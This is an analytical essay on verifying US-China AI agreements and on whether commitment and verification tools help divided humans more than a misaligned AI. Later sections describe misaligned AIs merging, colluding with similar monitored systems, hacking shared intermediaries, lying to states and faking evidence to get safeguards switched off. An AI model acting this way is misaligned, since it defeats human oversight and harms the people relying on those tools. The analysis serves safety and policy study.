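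A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in a manufacturer, but few ministers can check one, so they have to rely on experts. NIST, the American standards institute, had approved a method for generating random numbers, but in 2014 it told users to abandon the method after press reports that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST is the parent body of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has the US government's deepest expertise in testing AI models. China would want its own cryptographers to examine any protocol that CAISI proposed, and might still worry that they had missed a flaw.

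Export controls make joint hardware even harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. AsiaOne reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, and that Bessent told reporters Chinese companies were ordering few of them as they tried to build their own supply. Verification tools that work only on American chips would therefore cover a shrinking share of the chips China runs. A register of every chip's location would also help the United States enforce its export controls, so Beijing might see a proposal for one as a trade weapon.

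### The leader has more to lose

Equal inspections can expose the two sides unequally. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each state. A leak during inspections would cost the state with better AI 60, because its rival could copy its methods, but would cost the state behind only 10. If V is the value of the agreement to a state and S is the cost of a leak, the state gains on average as long as the chance of a leak, q, satisfies

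q < V/S.

The limit is about 17% for the leader, while the follower gains at any chance below 100%.

| Chance of a leak | Leader's average gain | Follower's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 |
| 5% | 7 | 9.5 |

The leader would reject the first arrangement, and the follower might conclude that the leader had never wanted an agreement. A side payment could help, since both would gain if the follower gave the leader 6. But it would be politically awkward for either China or the United States to pay the other to accept inspections.

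The two countries can also value an agreement differently. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent has described the lead of American AI companies as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the leader values an agreement at only 2, it will accept at most a 3% chance of a leak. The follower may also have doubts, because a limit that froze both sides' models at their current level would preserve the gap.

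### Armies, elections and judges

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be very hard to verify. It doesn't define a major operation or specify how closely a human must be involved. An officer could approve a thousand targets a day by pressing a button for each, and the log would look the same whether or not the officer had studied any of them. Neither army would willingly show the other its targeting software, and a quick update could remove the human from the process after the inspectors had left.

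States could exempt their armed forces from an agreement instead, but this would leave an obvious place to hide forbidden work. A company barred from training a large model in its own data centre could train it in a military one. An exemption might be tolerable if inspectors could at least count the chips at military sites and confirm there were too few for a large training run.

Changes of government are a more ordinary threat. American and Chinese officials held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice to staff it with diplomats and White House officials instead of institutions with technical skill and authority over advanced models.

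The new talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and his term ends in January 2029. A formal treaty would be more durable, but it would need approval from two thirds of the US Senate, and a later president could still withdraw. Inspectors in a data centre would notice if the other side stopped cooperating, but they couldn't force it to continue.

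*Local detours on a narrow path* raises a different concern about China's political system, warning that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It also gives an encouraging precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside two Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries. An AI agreement would require access to more sensitive sites.

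Someone would also have to rule on violations, and no existing body has the authority to do so. If a hash from a Chinese data centre didn't match, Beijing might blame a fault while Washington alleged fraud. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer nuclear breaches to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China both have a veto there. A new tribunal would conflict with the position of Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". For now, each state would have to judge violations and choose a response itself.

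### Tools first or political will first

Optimists think better tools would make more agreements possible. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that nations may be much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. In the invented example above, cutting the chance of a leak from 25% to 5% turns the leader's loss of 5 into a gain of 7, even though the leader values the agreement itself no more than before.

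Harack makes this case for the United States and China, and expects private customers to pay for some of the work. Customers want to know which model is answering them, and a company could use one set of tools to prove that it follows corporate standards, national laws and a treaty. However, commercial customers will mostly pay for protection against commercial threats, and rival states would need stronger protection than that.

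Sceptics reply that governments first have to want an agreement, and that engineers can then build what it needs. The history of nuclear verification supports them, since the Trilateral Initiative lost political support before anyone knew whether its equipment would work. Engineers also need to know what to build, and Amodo, which makes verification tools, says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

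The events of 2026 fit the sceptics' account better. Kratsios objected to global governance itself, and a more secure chip would not address that objection. There is little sign that Trump and Xi wanted to limit training and gave up only because they couldn't verify a limit. But leaders may avoid proposing rules that their advisers say can't be checked, so a lack of verification tools could have an effect that leaves little evidence.

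Waiting for political will would still be a mistake, because the tools take years to build and an AI disaster could change leaders' minds in a week. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) proposes setting up an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they wanted to. It argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed.

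Asia Society suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear misuse may be the easiest topic to start with, since neither country wants such capabilities to spread. Computer security is more delicate, because each government suspects the other of breaking into its networks. Talks on even the easier topics need suitable officials on both sides. CAISI can test models but can't block their release, and in April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days. China also lacks an agency with clear authority to assess the risks of advanced models. Asia Society calls this split between the people who understand the models and the people who can make decisions the "expertise-authority gap".

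### What aligned AI could change

Aligned AI could do much of the expert work on a treaty. It could draft the text in English and Chinese together, point out terms that have different meanings in the two legal systems, and check thousands of possible incidents for ones the text doesn't cover. Negotiators could then decide in advance whether a stolen model or a failed safety test requires an alert. But translation wouldn't have settled whether to use "SI" or "AI" in the September statements, because each government chose its own term.

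AI could also make the mathematics easier to check and understand. It could write a protocol's security proof in a form that a short program can check line by line, and each state could write its own checking program. An official could ask an AI what the proof assumes and what would happen if an assumption failed. Each government would probably want to use its own AI for this, since a rival's system might fail to mention a weakness. Even a correct proof wouldn't show that a real data centre is wired the way its diagram shows.

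Auditing might benefit most from AI, which could examine far more records than human inspectors and help a small agency test models that it now lacks the staff to understand. This would narrow the expertise half of the gap Asia Society describes. The agency would still need a law that gives it access and a leader who acts on its findings.

Better AI tools could also reduce the risk of a leak, which would expose the leading state more than its rival. They can't make the leading state value an agreement more than its lead. An honest AI adviser might persuade a government that racing is more dangerous than it had thought, but the adviser might equally conclude that the rival would cheat. It also couldn't declassify a test, supply the missing Senate votes or bind the next president.

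## Whether the tools help divided humans more than a unified AI

Thousands of copies of a misaligned AI that share a single goal can coordinate without treaties, inspectors or a Senate vote. This gives them an advantage over divided humans, but it is also the main reason to think that tools for commitment and private information sharing would help the humans more, because copies that already act together have little to gain from them.

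As a hypothetical example, suppose humans hold 90 units of resources but lose 40% of their value to division, leaving 54 to use against a misaligned AI. The AI holds 10 units and loses 5%, leaving 9.5. The humans own nine times as much as the AI, but their effective lead is only about 5.7 to 1. If better tools halve the human loss to 20%, the humans have 72 units to use and their lead rises to about 7.6 to 1. Even if the AI uses the same tools and halves its own loss, it gains only a quarter of a unit, and the humans still lead by about 7.4 to 1.

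Even a unified AI would suffer some miscoordination, which is Hammond and colleagues' term for agents with the same goal failing to work together. For example, two copies that can't reach each other might follow incompatible plans. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the others. Hammond and colleagues note that trading programs with similar strategies can destabilise a market by all buying or selling at once. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

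### If the AI side is divided too

The example assumes a single opponent. There might instead be several misaligned AIs from different companies, each with its own goal, and they would also have trouble trusting each other. Suppose these AIs together lose 30% of their 10 units, leaving 7. If tools halve the losses on both sides, the AIs have 8.5 units left instead of 7, and the humans' lead rises only from 7.7 to 8.5.

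| Share the AI side loses to division | Human lead without tools | Human lead if both sides halve their losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 10.8 | 9.6 |

The tools help the more divided side more. If the AIs lose 40%, as the humans do, the tools don't change the humans' lead, and if the AIs lose more than that, the lead shrinks. Humans are still better off against a divided opponent, since their lead is larger in the bottom row than in the top row, with or without tools. The worst outcome would be for the tools to unite AIs that had been at odds. If the AIs' loss fell from 50% to 5% while the humans' loss only halved, the humans' lead would drop from 10.8 to 7.6.

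AIs could also push humans aside without being fully united. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, to which no Africans were invited, European powers that distrusted each other agreed on rules for claiming African territory.

### Merging and reading code

Whether AIs would stay divided depends partly on how easily they could make deals. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and miss some deals because each has private information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on others, because the new company's managers and staff have their own aims.

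Dai argues that two AIs could merge without this drawback. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they own and know. Each would need to check the new AI only during its construction, which seems to Dai much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggests that any society of AIs might therefore merge into one by choice. AIs that couldn't merge might each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. That process might stop at two blocs, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

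The AIs would still have to agree on how much weight to give each other's goals. Suppose one wants factories and the other wants telescopes. A unit of resources builds either three factories or one telescope. If the joint AI values one factory as much as one telescope, it builds only factories. If it values a telescope more than three times as much as a factory, it builds only telescopes. Goals with diminishing returns would allow a compromise, but the two AIs would have to bargain over it much as states A and B did over their prize.

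Today's language models also lack a goal written down in one place that someone could copy out and average. Dai responds to such doubts by arguing that AI designers can explore many more types of mind than evolution did, and that some will be much better than humans at coordinating, which will help them compete.

Christiano expects less of a difference, at least for reasonably aligned AI systems, because he thinks they would coordinate in much the same way as humans. He therefore thinks that helping existing people and institutions cooperate is generally more valuable than, for example, research on AI agents that learn in groups. One reason to agree is that AIs aligned with rival owners will have conflicting goals. If two states want the same island, each state's AI will try to get it for that state.

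Both men could be right, which would be the hardest case for humans. Misaligned AIs could give up their separate goals in a merger, while aligned ones would need their owners' consent to do so. Dai has also pointed out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seems unable to merge with one that doesn't. Keeping AIs under human control may therefore make it harder for them to combine.

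Human rivals could imitate a merger by building a joint AI with agreed goals and supervising its training together. For this to matter, they would have to give the AI real power, and each would worry that the other had planted a hidden loyalty in it.

AIs that stay separate could try to read each other's code, as in program equilibrium, but this has worked badly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind received their opponents' code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. Cooperation based on mathematical proof has succeeded only among programs written in a special logical language. A language model is even harder to analyse, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program.

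Copies of one model can check each other more easily, by comparing hashes of their weights. But a copy on a rented server would need something like remote attestation to tell whether a message comes from another copy or from an investigator who has obtained the right hash. So even a unified AI has some use for these tools, and humans who control the hardware have a way to disrupt it.

### Experiments with language models

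Recent experiments suggest that separate AIs gain a great deal from commitment tools. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, each told to maximise its own points, in four games where the players do best as a group by cooperating but each is tempted not to. The study then added arrangements that game theorists expect to make cooperation worthwhile, and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved.

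| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |

Contracts work by reducing the payoff from betrayal. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

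Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that score best. The models achieved almost all of the possible gain when they had contracts, mediators or repeated play, but about 2% of it with no such arrangement. So competition among AIs doesn't necessarily prevent them from cooperating, and may even push them to cooperate once they have a way to enforce deals.

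These models had separate goals, so the results apply to a divided AI side. Another experiment comes closer to the case of copies. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. One model defected at every level.

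A selfish player can have a good reason to do this. Suppose a player is about to defect, and thinks that if it switches to cooperation, the other player will switch too with probability b. With the payoffs above, switching is worth 2b on average and defecting is worth 1, so the player should switch if b is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. But many of the models reasoned this way, and copies of a misaligned AI that also did so could cooperate without a contract, even if each copy cared only about itself.

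The models were also easy to mislead. When Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the similarity score came from coin tosses or die rolls, only two recognised that it was meaningless. The researchers warn that people could use invented scores to manipulate AI agents. Humans might exploit this weakness against a misaligned AI, but a misaligned AI could exploit it too, for example by persuading a rival's auditing system that the two systems were alike.

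This matters for any plan in which one AI monitors another. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or other people. An AI intermediary might be lenient with a system that reasons similarly, and models from different companies often behave alike, so using several gives less protection than it seems to. However, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across companies and generations and finds that they differ in how they cooperate, so AIs from different developers would not necessarily form a bloc.

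Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models submit programs that the other players could read. Some programs were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and others were deceptive. Readable code made cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it, even among players that were good at programming.

### Attacks on the tools

The numbers so far hold only if the tools work. A misaligned AI would have good reason to break or take control of them, especially if they are shared. Suppose the seven owners from the first example each guard their own records, and the misaligned AI has an independent 20% chance of breaking into each set. It would have about a 1 in 78,000 chance of getting all seven sets. If the owners instead put all their records into one AI intermediary, which the misaligned AI has a 10% chance of breaking into, the misaligned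 AI would steal fewer records on average but would have a 1 in 10 chance of getting them all.

An AI that controlled the intermediary could also lie to its users, for example by telling each state that the others were cheating. This might leave them more divided than they would have been without any tools. If working tools raised the humans' effective resources from 54 to 72, but compromised ones cut them to 36, using the tools would help on average only if the chance of a compromise were below 50%. The acceptable chance is actually lower, because the AI can choose when to lie. It might let the intermediary give accurate answers for years, then falsify one that decides whether humans act together.

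The risk that the AI breaks into the tool depends on how good it is at hacking networks and on where the tool runs. An intermediary on an ordinary company's servers would be a poor place for a state's secrets. A guarded site would be harder to enter, and its owners could use their own AI systems to find its weaknesses first.

The cryptography behind the tools can also be broken. Most encryption and digital signatures are secure only because nobody knows a fast method for solving certain mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved such a method impossible, so an AI good enough at mathematics might find one.

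Such a discovery would affect each tool differently. It would not let anyone recover a secret from a single share, but anyone who broke the encryption on the Danish auction's database could have read every bid. Remote attestation depends on digital signatures, so a weakness in the signature method could let someone forge attestations without attacking the chip. Most homomorphic encryption relies on different mathematical problems from many older methods, so it might survive a discovery that broke those methods.

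Secrets are at greater risk than commitments. If a signature method becomes weak, the parties can sign their agreement again with a better one. But re-encrypting a secret doesn't protect it if a rival has already copied the old encrypted version, because the rival can decrypt that copy once it learns how.

A researcher who found such a weakness might warn the people who depend on the method, but a misaligned AI would have no reason to tell anyone. Rivals might then keep trusting a tool that the AI had already broken.

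Some designs give an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit. The glass splitters in Cankaya's data-centre scheme run no software, so an AI can't hack them over a network. One suggestion in a discussion of Forethought's proposals was to run an older, cheaper model alongside the newest one and investigate whenever they disagree. The older model would probably be less capable of scheming, though it might also be easier to trick.

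### Cartels, coups and threats

Members of some human groups should remain unable to trust each other. Companies that fix prices often stop cooperating because each can secretly undercut the rest. With secure multiparty computation, they could check every month whether any member had sold below the agreed price, without creating shared price lists for investigators to find. A smart contract could then take the cheating company's deposit.

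A coup has a similar weakness, because an officer who approaches the wrong colleague may be arrested. A secret assurance contract would let officers pledge their support without anyone learning their names unless enough of them signed. Citizens who wanted to resist a dictator could use the same kind of contract.

Tools that make promises believable also make threats believable. Hammond and colleagues add that a commitment can push risks onto other people. For example, a company might bind its AI agents never to pay for certain kinds of damage, leaving its customers or neighbours to bear the cost.

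Forethought accepts that these dangers are serious but still expects some versions of the technology to do more good than harm. It argues that somebody will build the technology anyway, perhaps with less thought for the risks, and that better coordination could also help society act against cartels and plotters. It favours carefully chosen versions, such as open systems that help groups reach decisions and widely available tools that look for weaknesses in a constitution or a company's rules. It isn't yet confident about which versions are best.

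This is a good argument for open tools, but rivals with secrets need confidential ones. A system that can hide a warhead design from inspectors can probably also hide a price agreement from a regulator. One compromise would be to keep the data secret but publish a register of who is using the system and what kind of question they are asking. Governments comparing records of AI accidents would lose little by registering. If competitors registered a joint calculation about prices, the authorities would soon question them. But criminals wouldn't register, and they can download much of the software for free.

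By the asymmetry argument, the tools should also help plotters less than the general public, because a small group with a clear common interest already finds it easier to organise. But the tools are best at removing distrust, which is the main obstacle for plotters. The public is often held back by disagreement about what it wants, and the tools do less to resolve that.

### Losses that the tools can't reach

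The first example assumed that the tools would halve the humans' 40% loss. Suppose that 12 of the 40 percentage points come from hidden information, 12 from distrust of promises, 8 from conflicting aims and 8 from the time it takes people to consent. The tools can directly reduce only the first two, which total 24 points. To halve the overall loss, they would have to remove 20 of those 24 points, or five sixths. If they removed half of them, humans would lose 28%, and their lead over the unified AI would rise from 5.7 to 6.8 rather than 7.6.

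Dai thinks people usually fail to cooperate because they can't enforce deals, more than because they can't agree on terms, though nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. In his example from academic research, universities can easily reward people for publishing papers, because papers are easy to count, but they have no enforceable way to reward work on the most important problems. If he is right, the tools could address much of the loss from failed cooperation, especially once AI can judge things that are hard to count.

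The US-China talks of 2026 point the other way, because better inspections would not have answered the main American objections.

Even groups that want to cooperate can clash over the rules. Glass ran a tournament between nine strategies written in plain language. When two strategies met, each in turn decided whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and worked out what each strategy would do. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best.

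Two of these strategies differed in how they treated a third that always shared. One punished the third by taking from it, because its sharing also rewarded exploiters. The other punished any strategy that took from the third. The two therefore took from each other, although both favoured cooperation and each could read the other in full. States could disagree in the same way about whether to punish a neutral country that trades with a treaty-breaker, however much they knew about each other.

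The time people need to consent to an agreement may matter most when their opponent is fast. Even if AI cut the bargaining over a treaty to a day, two states might still need six months to ratify it, while a unified AI could change its plans within minutes.

States could save time by agreeing in a treaty that every member will immediately disconnect certain systems if specified evidence of a dangerous AI appears. But an automatic response can go badly wrong. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to overrule it but trusted it. A misaligned AI might also fake the specified evidence to make humans switch off systems that protect them. Members could reduce the danger by automating only steps they can quickly reverse.

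### When the claim holds

The invented examples follow a general rule. Let h be the share of their resources that humans lose to division, and a the share that the AI side loses. If the tools remove a fraction r of the human loss and a fraction s of the AI side's loss, the humans' effective lead grows only if

r × h/(1 − h) > s × a/(1 − a).

If the humans lose 40% and the AI loses 5%, the tools favour the humans until the AI removes nearly 13 times as large a fraction of its loss as the humans do of theirs. If the AI side loses 30%, a fraction about 1.6 times as large is enough to end the humans' advantage. Separate AIs might well manage that, because they could read a contract in seconds and wouldn't have to persuade a legislature. The claim that the tools help humans more is therefore strong when humans face copies of one misaligned model, but much weaker when they face several AIs that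 can make deals with each other.

Humans can try to keep s low. Platforms for contracts and payments could refuse to serve AI agents unless a known person or company is responsible for them. This would make it harder for misaligned AIs to buy from each other or post bonds, though they could still use a blockchain that is open to anyone.

Raising r is harder, and governments would have to start early. AIs could adopt a new tool the day it appeared, while states might need years to test it, so a tool that became available to everyone during a crisis could help the AIs first. The tools must also withstand attack by the AI they are meant to help contain. Rivals would be safer dividing secrets among several guarded sites and using simple equipment that both could inspect than relying on a single chip maker or AI intermediary. But if human losses come mostly from conflicting aims and slow consent,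 r will stay small however secure the tools are.
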